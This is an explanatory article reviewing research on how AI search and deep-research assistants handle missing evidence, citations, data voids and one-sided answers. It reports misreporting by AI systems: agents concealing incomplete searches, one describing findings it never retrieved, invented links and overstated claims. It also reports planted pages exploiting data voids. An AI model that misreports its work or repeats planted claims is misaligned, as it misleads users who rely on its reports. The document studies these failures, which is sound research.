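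An assistant could apply these rules to the institute by naming the places it checked. Writing "The regulator's register lists no complaint, and I could not find the board's minutes" lets readers check the claim and see what is left to search. "There is no evidence of a complaint" does not distinguish an empty register from a missing one, and it is false, because the employee's post is evidence.

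### Do models notice that their evidence is incomplete?

Min and colleagues gave three fairly small models 2,500 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same question and the same facts, none of which mentioned the item in question. The two cases differed in whether the evidence covered everything the question asked about.

The table shows how often each model wrongly answered "no" when the evidence was incomplete, and how often it wrongly answered "unknown" when the evidence was complete. The last two columns give the results when the prompt stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

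| Model | Wrong "no" | Wrong "unknown" | Wrong "no", with rule and reasoning | Wrong "unknown", with rule and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 21.6% | 27.9% | 4.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 0.9% | 24.8% | 4.9% |

Stating the rule and asking for reasoning helped mainly when the evidence was labelled as complete or partial. When the models had to infer incompleteness from the type of source, they recognised it at most 28% of the time under any of the four prompts the paper reports in detail. The same weakness appeared with real conference proceedings, where Haiku, given the rule and asked to reason, answered correctly every time it saw complete lists of titles but only 28% of the time when it saw partial ones. This is worrying for the institute because a page of search results is a partial list that is seldom labelled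 as one.

Stronger models also miss documents, often without telling the user. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested three agents on finding every document that met some condition in large closed collections, such as every medical paper reporting a certain drug reaction. GPT-6.1-Sol found 63% of the matching documents, GPT-6-Astra 70% and Claude Opus 5.5 82%. The GPT agents mostly wrote filtering rules and read only a small part of each collection, while Opus usually split the collection among helper models. In 184 of 200 runs, the GPT agents' final messages did not acknowledge that the search was incomplete. Opus said that its results might be incomplete in 72 of 100 runs, and in another 27 it mentioned some limitation but did not say this.

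These results give a rough idea of f, the chance that a search finds an available record. The share of documents the GPT agents found dropped from 80–84% to 48–53% as the collections grew from a tenth of their full size to the whole. With f = 0.5 and every other probability equal to 1, finding nothing would only halve the odds of a complaint. The researchers could count what the agents missed because the contents of the *MExAS* collections were known, which is not true of the whole web.

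A user's assurance can also lead an assistant to overlook a missing record. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) withheld a record that agents needed before acting. In some runs, the user claimed that someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory. The agents responded more to that claim than to the missing record alone. If a user writes that the minutes support the board, the assistant should attribute that statement to the user, because it has not seen the minutes.

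### Tests that take the evidence away

*LiveBrowseComp* reports an experiment that uses the older BrowseComp questions and a fixed library of documents. To imitate a missing record, the researchers deleted the pages that contained the answers. Working from memory, six models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four tries. When they could search the library without those pages, the average fell to 6.2%. Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%.

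The score may have dropped because the remaining pages, some of which looked relevant, led the models to wrong answers, or because the models abandoned correct guesses they could not confirm. The score doesn't separate the two explanations, because it counts declining to answer as a failure. *LiveBrowseComp* treats the whole drop as a fault and argues that a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when its search finds no support. That makes sense for a quiz, but a report on a disputed closure should at least tell the reader that the answer came from memory.

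Chandradevan and colleagues recorded when models declined to answer. They removed the Wikipedia articles needed to answer 557 questions and varied what the search tool returned. The ordinary tool returned irrelevant passages. A second version returned a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. A third version's message also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". In a separate condition, they kept the ordinary tool and instructed the model to answer "unknown" if it had no evidence. They put this instruction in the system prompt, where developers give a model its standing instructions.

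The table shows how often the models declined to answer, averaged over the two sets of questions.

| Model | Ordinary results | Ordinary results, instruction in system prompt | Tool reports finding nothing | Tool also suggests "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
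| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 6% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | not tested | 1% | 5% |

The Qwen models and Haiku seldom declined to answer when the search tool returned irrelevant passages, but they declined much more often when it reported finding nothing. The problem was partly that the irrelevant passages came with no notice that the search had failed.

When the tool reported finding nothing, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 largely ignored this and answered from memory. Opus's answers were correct about 45% of the time and wrong, or too hedged to count as correct, about 47% of the time, though automatic scoring may have counted some good answers as wrong. Opus did fairly well from memory because the questions were about facts in Wikipedia, which it had probably learned in training. It is unlikely to remember anything about the institute beyond the wiki article.

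When Search-R1, the small agent that stopped early in *EchoSpec*, gave a wrong answer after the tool had reported finding nothing, 72% of the time its reasoning described a finding it had never retrieved. In one run, it wrote "I found out that" after four searches in a row had returned nothing.

Adding a warning to the ordinary results made Qwen3-8B and Haiku decline only about 1 to 5 percentage points more often, so the tool apparently has to withhold the irrelevant passages too. But a real search tool can't reliably detect when it has failed. The most sensitive detector that Chandradevan and colleagues tried, a language model judging the passages, caught 61% to 71% of the unanswerable questions but also blocked results for 28% to 36% of the answerable ones.

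### Searching can make models less willing to decline

Just having a search tool may make a model less cautious. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) compared nine models with and without search. Search raised the models' average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that they correctly declined from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025.

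Whether models declined to answer seemed to depend heavily on the pages they retrieved. They declined 89% to 99% of the time when every page indicated that the question had no answer, but 16% to 20% of the time when every page seemed to support an answer. Only 13% to 22% of the pages retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Some of the difference in how often models declined may come from the questions, since a question that many pages describe as unsolved is easier to recognise as unanswerable.

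People publish what they know far more often than what they don't, so nobody is likely to have written a page saying that the reason for the institute's closure is unknown. But the wiki article looks like support for an answer.

A prompt with examples of declining to answer raised the rate of correct abstention from 50.2% to 63.4% in six of the models, while accuracy on answerable questions dropped by about two points. GPT-4o-mini also declined less often after a run of answerable questions, so first asking when the institute opened and who ran it may make a confident answer about its closure more likely.

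The unanswerable questions in this test asked about future events, contained false assumptions or left out necessary details. The question "why did the institute close?" is different because it looks answerable, while a question about the 2030 World Cup winner obviously can't be answered yet.

### Why training discourages "I don't know"

The reward that trained Search-R1 depends only on whether the final answer is right. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average than declining.

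In *EchoSpec*, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and tested it on questions whose supporting article they had deleted. The model declined to answer 47% of the time before training, but only 3% to 14% of the time within 100 training steps, depending on the run.

The 47% figure overstates how well the untrained model noticed missing evidence. All the models tested declined to answer only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the article was missing than when it was present. Much of the caution lost in training was therefore a general reluctance to answer, which training could remove without affecting the model's ability to notice missing evidence.

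A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

Answering is better than declining when this is greater than 0, which means

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 3, the confidence threshold for answering is 3/4. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer, while at 70% it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. With no penalty (λ = 0), the threshold is 0 and guessing always raises the expected score.

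The penalty of 0.1 in *EchoSpec* sets a threshold of about 9%, which applies only when the model has found the article with the answer.

GRPO, a common training method, can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. The model attempts the same question several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose that two of eight attempts decline, earning 0, and six are wrong, earning −λ. The average is −0.75λ, so declining is 0.75λ above average and a wrong answer is 0.25λ below it. The standard deviation is about 0.433λ. After the division, declining scores about +1.73 and a wrong answer about −0.58, whatever the value of λ.

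With this division and a penalty of 0.1, the model was declining to answer 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Yang and colleagues therefore left the division out, which let the size of the penalty control how cautious the model became.

The rule can help us think about the institute, even though nobody could train a model on that question without knowing the answer. If the board's notice and the employee's post are equally strong evidence and the odds started even, each explanation has a probability of 50% (ignoring the chance that both are partly true). Under the rule, an assistant should decline to name a cause if λ = 3, but should choose one if λ = 0.5, because the threshold is then 1/3. The confidence a report needs therefore depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be. An assistant that declines to name a cause can still set out both accounts and say which records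 would help decide between them.

### Measuring how often models guess

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, includes a factual knowledge test called AA-Omniscience in its overall ranking. The test measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. The company calls this the hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right.

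In the Artificial Analysis results from early September, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model can have a low hallucination rate and still answer few questions correctly, so readers need to consider both figures. If a model gets 60% of the questions right and guesses on half of the rest, it answers 20% of all questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis's October ranking gives accuracy twice as much weight as avoiding wrong guesses.

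AA-Omniscience tests what models recall from training, so it doesn't show how they behave after a failed search. A model that rarely guesses from memory might still answer confidently after finding a wiki article that plainly states an answer.

### When one page fills the gap

A data void seldom looks empty to an assistant, because whatever pages do exist on the topic go to the top of the results.

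Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, studied how ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro respond when a single page with a made-up claim fills a gap in the record. Such a page appeared in 31% of 504 responses. The share was 42% for pages that search engines could readily find. Of the 149 responses that cited the page or used its content, only 26.8% carried a warning, such as a note that the claim was unconfirmed.

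Sceptical questions led assistants to warn the user more often, in 41% of the responses that used the page, compared with 16% after neutral questions. But sceptical wording did not reliably keep the page out of responses. The page appeared in 27% to 30% of responses to sceptical questions, depending on the assistant, and in 29% to 32% of responses to neutral ones. When questions included more of the page's vocabulary, it appeared in 38% to 39% of responses. A user who has just read the wiki article and repeats its phrases may also make the page more likely to appear.

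An earlier audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, found much less trouble. It examined 416 responses from four chatbots in April 2025, using prompts about false claims from a network of Kremlin-linked websites. Only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites. A month earlier, the company NewsGuard had reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers, and it suggested that Russian actors were deliberately flooding the web to influence chatbots.

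According to the audit, data voids are a better explanation than flooding. Nearly all the references to the network came in response to prompts about obscure details that mainstream outlets had not covered, whereas successful flooding should have affected broader prompts too. The evidence is limited because the study used only 13 prompts and did not test every other explanation. A data void and deliberate manipulation can also occur together, since someone may plant a page because a topic has little coverage.

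The 5% and 31% figures measure different things. The audit counted responses that endorsed a false claim, while Guerra and colleagues counted any appearance of the planted page, even with a warning. Reputable outlets had also debunked some of the false claims used in the audit, so the chatbots had contrary reporting to draw on. The institute's case falls somewhere between the two tests because the board's notice gives another account, but no independent reporter has investigated either account.

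In the audit, 30 responses mentioned the network's sites without endorsing a claim, and about a third of these presented the sites as part of a set of "conflicting reports". That phrase fits the institute's case, where two parties do disagree, but it makes a fabricated claim look like one side of a genuine dispute. An assistant needs to check who is making each claim before it uses the phrase.

Search engines seldom warn users about a void. Google used to show a banner on some searches saying that the results might not be reliable. Robertson and colleagues saw it on about 0.02% of their queries in October 2023 and on none in September 2024, although the quality of the results had barely changed. Their classifier found 29 to 58 times as many low-quality voids as Google had marked. Even without a banner, someone reading a results page can notice that it contains little besides a wiki and its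 copies, but an assistant's user sees only the finished paragraph unless the assistant mentions how little it found.

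## Whether the cited pages support the report and whether it gives both sides

Suppose the report on the institute contains the sentence "The board forced the director out because of a complaint", with a link to the wiki article. A reader can check whether the link opens, whether the page is on topic, whether it supports the sentence, and whether the sentence makes a stronger claim than the page does. Here the link opens, and the article is about the institute and supports most of the sentence. But if the article kept the employee's wording, it states only that the board acted *after* a complaint, so it doesn't support the report's claim that the complaint was the cause.

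These checks compare the report with the pages it cites. They don't test whether those pages are accurate, so a sentence can pass every check even if its only source is an anonymous post.

### Dead links and invented ones

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 23,000 links from ten models and agents, mostly from 2025. Between 5% and 18% of the links were dead, depending on the model. They looked for a saved copy of each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If there was no copy, they counted the link as invented.

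The table shows five of the ten, as percentages of all the links each one gave.

| Model | Dead links | Dead, with an archived copy | Dead, with no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5 | 5.2 | 13.3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9 | 1.1 | 4.8 |

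Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds, mainly because they left out links that they could not classify. But they also acknowledge that they may have counted some real links as invented, because a real page that the archive never saved looks the same as an invented one.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let D be the share of links that are dead, S the share that are dead but archived, and a the probability that the archive saved a real page before it vanished. The share of real pages among the dead links is then about S/a, which leaves

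invented share ≈ D − S/a

For OpenAI Deep Research, D is 10.1% and S is 6.6%. If the archive saved every page (a = 1), the invented share is 3.5%. If it saved 80%, the share falls to about 1.9%, and at 65% it is roughly zero. Even at 65%, Gemini Deep Research would have invented about 10.5% of its links. GPT-4o's estimate is the same for any value of a, because none of its 34 or so dead links had an archived copy. If many of those pages had been real, the archive would probably have saved at least one.

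An archive may save only part of a small institute's website. If the Wayback Machine kept only the front page, a genuine link to the institute's minutes would count as invented.

The share of dead links also depends on the question's subject. In a second test, of 168,021 links from three newer models, it ranged from 5.4% for business questions to 11.4% for theology, with history at 8.3%.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave the three models a small program that tests links, and let them correct their own answers. GPT-5.1's share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, and the other two models also ended below 1%. The program could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because the site blocked automated visitors. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the program but kept returning links that had already failed.

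This fix could backfire on a historical question. An assistant that cites only live links might replace a dead link to the institute's own website with a live link to a copy of the wiki article. Linking to an archived copy of the institute's page would be better.

### Relevant pages that don't support the sentence

A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the sentence citing it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. A program matched each citation to the sentences it covered, and a language model judged whether the cited page was on topic and whether it supported those sentences.

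| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The other four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fell within these ranges. Three open-weight models did worse overall and often failed to produce a cited report. The paper lists 130 questions, but every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, so each model may have answered only 30.

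Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. The links kept working and the cited pages stayed on topic, but the pages supported the models' claims less often.

| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
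| 150 | 17% | 58% |

They suggest that a model with too much material starts to confuse which page contained what. This is plausible, but the scoring may also explain part of the fall. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it in that passage. Suppose that a page supports the sentence next to its citation 90% of the time, and each earlier sentence 30% of the time. With k sentences per citation, the score is

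[0.9 + 0.3(k − 1)] / k

If every sentence has its own citation (k = 1), the score is 90%. With one citation for every four sentences, it is 45%, even though each citation fits its own sentence just as well. The rule is defensible because a reader may also assume that a citation at the end of a paragraph covers all of it. But it makes the score depend on how often a model cites as well as how accurately. If longer searches led to longer passages between citations, measured support would fall even if accuracy stayed the same.

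The judge of support gave a statement a zero if the page contradicted it, if the page didn't mention it, or if the judge was unsure, so GPT-5.4's 48% doesn't mean that half of its statements were false. The judge of relevance read only the first 5,000 characters of each page. The paper doesn't mention such a limit for the judge of support, but if there was one, that judge would have missed anything further down a long page.

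More searching can help an assistant find the right answer while making its citations less accurate, so the fall in support doesn't contradict the evidence that assistants stop searching too soon. An assistant looking into the institute could search for a long time and then cite only the notice, the post and any records it found.

Many citations support only part of a claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test with biomedical questions, therefore used three grades. Of 3,342 real citations from the model DeepSeek-V4, 41% supported the claim, 46% supported part of it and 13% pointed to the wrong paper. A yes-or-no judge would have to count each partial match as either right or wrong. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so some of the partial matches may be fully supported in the body of the paper.

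Even when a cited page supports a claim, the model may not have got the claim from that page. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a model that answers from retrieved passages. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. A model could therefore reproduce the story of the forced departure from its training data and then cite whichever page matches it. The citation would be accurate but would misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

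### How DeepTRACE scores citations

Onweller and colleagues tested models inside their own research agent. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues instead put 303 questions to nine search and deep research products as the public sees them. The results describe those products as of 27 August 2025. Experts in various fields supplied 135 of the questions, and the other 168 were debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments on both sides of public controversies.

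For each answer, a language model fills in two tables, with a row for every statement and a column for every source that the answer lists. In the first table, C, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source. In the second, F, a cell is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. Two scores compare the tables:

citation accuracy = Σ(C × F) / ΣC

citation thoroughness = Σ(C × F) / ΣF

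C × F is 1 only where a statement cites a source that supports it. Accuracy is the share of citations that are correct. Thoroughness is the share of possible correct citations that the answer included.

The paper works through an example with seven statements and five sources.

| Statement | Sources cited | Sources cited that support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | none |
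| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | none |
| 7 | none | none |

Four of the seven citations are correct, so accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The second table contains ten matches between statements and supporting sources, and the answer cites four of them, so thoroughness is 4/10. Statements 3 and 6 both have bad citations. Statement 3 is unsupported because none of the five sources backs it. At least one source does support statement 6, but the answer cites the wrong one. A reader who follows the citations would see both fail and couldn't tell that statement 6 needs only a different link.

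The table gives the results, in percent, for five deep research products. "Unsupported" is the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports.

| Product | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Unsupported | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 79.1 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 54.7 | 15.2 |
| YouChat Deep Research | 72.3 | 83.5 | 74.6 | 63.1 | 19.6 |
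| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1 | 13.2 | 90.2 | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.0 | 9.1 | 97.5 | 63.1 | 5.6 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 50.3 or 40.3 | 27.1 | 53.6 | 80.1 | 11.2 |

The conference version of *DeepTRACE* gives Gemini's accuracy as 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text, the same mismatch as in the 2025 preprint. The text also calls the result "problematic", a label the paper reserves for scores below 50%, while the table puts it one category higher.

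Other figures look odd too. For GPT-5 Deep Research, 87.5% of statements were relevant, and 12.5% of the relevant ones were unsupported. These figures add up to exactly 100, as they do in two other columns of the paper's table, although the definitions don't require it. This may be a coincidence, or the researchers may have derived one figure from the other by mistake. It is also hard to reconcile the finding that 58% of Perplexity's citations were accurate with the finding that almost none of its relevant statements had support, since a citation is accurate only if a source supports the statement.

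In the audit, a language model judged whether the cited pages supported the products' statements. It agreed only moderately with people and could not read about 15% of the pages. The audit is therefore good evidence that these products often cited pages that didn't support their statements, but it doesn't reliably show how often each product did.

### Sentences that go further than the page

A judge who asks only whether a page supports a sentence can miss an exaggeration. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists five ways a sentence can go beyond what a page says, even when the page is relevant. In one example, a page suggested that men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague, and the answer stated that they were.

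The table applies the five kinds to the institute, with invented wording.

| What the sentence exaggerates | Page | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The director left after a complaint | The director left because of a complaint |
| Certainty | The board may have known in March | The board knew in March |
| Scope | One former employee blamed the board | Staff blamed the board |
| Time | In 2011 a trustee still had the minutes | A trustee has the minutes |
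| Number | The institute owed £50,000 to £80,000 | The institute owed £80,000 |

Each change is small, but for a contested question the first three could decide which account the reader believes.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether language models notice such changes. They collected 198 pairs of sentences, each with one source passage. In each pair, one sentence matched the passage and the other exaggerated it in a single respect. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated how well the passage supported each sentence. The models failed to rate the accurate sentence higher in 47.2% of cases. The failure rate fell to 24.5% when the researchers asked about the strength of the claim in the prompt.

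Simply counting the words that the sentence shared with the passage failed less often (32.8%) than the models did with the ordinary prompt. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because a tie counted as a failure and they had only a few grades to choose from. Still, giving both sentences full marks doesn't identify the exaggerated one. The researchers chose passages that were easy to exaggerate, so their figures don't show how often reports exaggerate, but they do suggest that audits with an ordinary question about support, like the one in *DeepTRACE*, count some exaggerated sentences as accurate.

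In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested how often seven systems, including several released since mid-2026, overstate their sources. They extracted the main conclusions from each report. For each conclusion, one agent searched the cited pages for support, while another searched the same pages for anything that limited or contradicted it. A judge then compared the conclusion with this evidence and scored it from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

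The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more, the threshold the researchers use for "materially overstated", and the share that scored 4 or 5. The reports answered 65 technical research questions.

| System | Overstated (3 to 5) | Severely overstated (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open agent) | 55% | 12% |
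| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open agent) | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

Three other sets of questions gave similar results. The exact rates are uncertain because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's verdicts of 3 or more.

Luna stays much closer to its sources here than Sonnet 5 does, although in Xiao and Yu's test a user's wrong guess easily misled Luna, while Sonnet 5 ignored such guesses. A model's caution at one stage of research evidently does not reliably predict its caution at another.

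The models opened few of the pages they cited (19% for Luna and 2% for Sonnet 5). For the rest, they relied on search-result snippets, which were typically about 585 characters long for Luna. A snippet of the employee's post might include "the board forced the director out" but omit "from what I heard" two lines later.

Singha Roy and colleagues tried two remedies. They gave the models the full text of the cited pages and added an instruction to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The table shows the share of overstated conclusions.

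| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| Instruction only | 26% | 44% |
| Full pages only | 23% | 51% |
| Full pages and instruction | 12% | 25% |

Using both together worked far better than using either alone, presumably because a model can't account for a limitation it hasn't read, and often ignores one it has read unless asked about it. The reports became longer, and in the examples they usually kept the same central conclusion but stated more of its conditions.

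The models also overstated more when asked which of two approaches was more promising, because they dropped qualifications to justify a choice. "Who is right about the closure, the board or the employee?" calls for the same kind of choice.

An important weakness of this method for disputed histories is that it compares a conclusion only with the pages the report cites. If a report cites the wiki article and four copies of it, the agent looking for contrary evidence finds none, and the claim "the board forced the director out" gets a perfect score.

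### Auditing a report claim by claim

Checking a long report by hand is slow because the reader has to work out which passage supports which sentence. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that research agents keep a map of this as they work. The map links each claim to the reasoning behind it and the passages it rests on, and labels each link as support, contradiction, refinement or prerequisite. Four measures then describe how easy the report is to audit:

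- coverage, the share of claims that a reader can trace back to a source
- soundness, the share of citations whose source really supports the claim
- contradiction transparency, the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses
- audit effort, the average time an expert needs to check a claim

Suppose the report on the institute makes four claims: the board announced a lack of money (citing the notice), a former employee disputed this (citing the post), the board forced the director out (citing the wiki), and the staff learned of the closure from the newspaper (citing nothing). Coverage is 3/4 because the last claim has no citation. Soundness is 3/3 because each cited page supports its claim. Transparency is 1/1 because the report discloses the one conflict, between the notice and the post.

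The report gets those good scores even though it states the employee's version as fact. The map has no label for copying, so the wiki article looks like an independent source. If the assistant noticed the copying, a "copied from" label would show that the third claim depends on the same post as the second.

Contradiction transparency is the most useful of the four for contested questions, but it is the hardest to measure because someone must first list all the conflicts between the sources, then calculate what share the report disclosed. An omission may not count as a contradiction.

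Rasheed and colleagues also propose, as an overall standard, that checking a report should take much less effort than producing it. This is reasonable if "effort" means the work a person would have needed to do the research. If it means the agent's own effort, few reports could meet the standard, since an agent writes one in minutes and a careful reader can easily spend that long on a single disputed claim. The paper is a proposal and doesn't score existing products.

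### One-sided answers

*DeepTRACE* counts an answer to a debate question as one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for each side. The five deep research products gave one-sided answers to 55% to 95% of the debate questions. ARI, another YouChat product, gave no one-sided answers, so the problem is avoidable. However, 63% of ARI's relevant statements were unsupported.

An answer counted as overconfident if it was one-sided and used the most confident language. The deep research products gave overconfident answers to at most 20% of the debate questions, while the rate for ordinary AI search ranged from 19% for You.com to 82% for Perplexity. Deep research reports were therefore more careful in tone, but many still left out the other side, and readers can't tell from the tone that an argument is missing.

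The answers were one-sided partly because many of the questions were worded to favour one side. When Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5 Deep Research why we should ban bottled water, it argued mainly for a ban, and when they asked why we should not, it argued mainly against one. Someone who asks for reasons in favour arguably gets what they asked for, but someone who asks "Why did the board force the director out?" may not know that there is another account.

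The definition also requires only one opposing statement, so a report with forty statements for the employee's account and one for the board's is not one-sided. High rates are therefore damning, but a low rate would be weak evidence of fairness. The products have changed since August 2025, and the audit of newer systems by Singha Roy and colleagues did not measure one-sidedness.

### When a balanced answer is wrong

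*DeepTRACE* doesn't measure which side has the better evidence. It counts an answer as one-sided if the answer rejects a baseless claim without giving any argument for that claim, but not if it presents the claim as a respectable alternative.

Language models make the second mistake, which journalists call false balance. Some did so with the revisionist histories in Ortu and colleagues' study and with Kremlin-linked fabrications. No published test seems to measure how often false balance appears in deep research reports, so the rest of this argument is based on reasoning rather than evidence.

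Suppose that exactly one of two accounts is right, and the evidence gives the stronger one a probability p. A report that treats them equally suggests to the reader that the probability is 50%, which is wrong by p − 0.5. A report that gives only the stronger account suggests that it is certain, which is wrong by 1 − p. The two errors are equal when

p − 0.5 = 1 − p, so p = 0.75

Suppose readers take a report at face value, so a balanced report leaves them thinking each account is 50% likely and a one-sided report leaves them certain of the account it favors. If that account is 95% likely to be true, the balanced report misleads them by 45 percentage points and the one-sided report by 5. If it is 60% likely, the errors are 10 points and 40. At least for these readers, equal treatment is therefore the worse choice once one account is more than 75% likely.

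A report can avoid both errors by giving each account and stating how strong the evidence for it is. The reader also learns that there was a dispute, which is part of the institute's history even if one side was mistaken.

A report may need to treat one claim as settled and another as disputed. Suppose newly found bank statements show that the institute couldn't pay its staff in its last three months. The report should then state plainly that the money had run out and that the employee was wrong to call this an excuse. Still calling the finances "disputed" would be false balance. But the statements wouldn't show whether the board had also forced the director out, so giving the board the benefit of the doubt on that point too would overstate the evidence.

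All of this depends on a sensible value for p. An assistant that mistook copies of the wiki article for separate witnesses would put the employee's account at about 97%, and the rule above would then justify leaving out the board's account. With one witness on each side, p is 50%, and the two accounts deserve equal treatment.

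## Instructions and methods that make assistants look for counter-evidence

An assistant can treat two accounts fairly only if it has found both, and a question worded as if one account were true tends to lead to pages that repeat it. Looking for counter-evidence, meaning evidence against the answer the assistant currently favours, takes deliberate effort that both assistants and people often don't make.

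### Why confirming a guess is a weak test

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule. To discover the rule, they proposed other triples, and the experimenter said whether each one fitted. A natural guess is "even numbers that go up by two", and a natural test is 8, 10, 12. That triple fits the rule, and so does every other triple that fits the guess, because the rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only a triple that breaks the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, can show that the guess is too narrow.

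*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that six of the 29 people got the rule right the first time they announced one, and 21 got it right eventually. On average, the six had tried 1.79 triples that did not fit their current guess for every one that fitted it. Among those whose first announcement was wrong, the ratio was 0.24.

Trying triples that fit the guess can be useful. In Wason's task, every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule, so it always gets a yes and can't expose the error. If the guess instead covers every triple that fits the rule and some that don't, a triple that fits the guess can get a no and expose the error, while a triple that breaks the guess always gets a no and reveals nothing. Klayman and Ha made this point in 1987. A test is useful if its result would probably be different if the guess were wrong.

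Checking how much money the institute had when it closed is a better test of the employee's story than checking whether the director left in 2009. The institute closed that year, so the director would have left under either account.

### How language models choose their tests

Jhaveri and colleagues tested eleven models on a version of Wason's task, counting the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning as two. Each model played 80 games of up to 45 turns, and each game started with a triple that fitted at least four plausible rules.

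Every model mostly proposed triples that fitted its own guess about the rule. Depending on the model, about one in eight to two in five triples did not fit. Models that proposed a higher share of these tended to find the rule more often, but other abilities mattered too. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, even though its share of triples that did not fit fell from a third to an eighth.

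The researchers then tried two methods psychologists had developed for people. In "think in opposites", the model picks a property of its last triple and proposes a triple with the opposite property. In "dual goal", it looks for two rules at once, one for triples labelled DAX and one for the rest, labelled MED. The table shows how often models found the rule, averaged from the paper's results for each model.

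| Models | No added method | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that reasoned first | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five that answered directly | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's headline improvement, from 42% to 56%, matches the average for models that reasoned before answering. Models that answered directly gained little from being told to think in opposites and did slightly worse when given two goals, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the second rule implied before answering.

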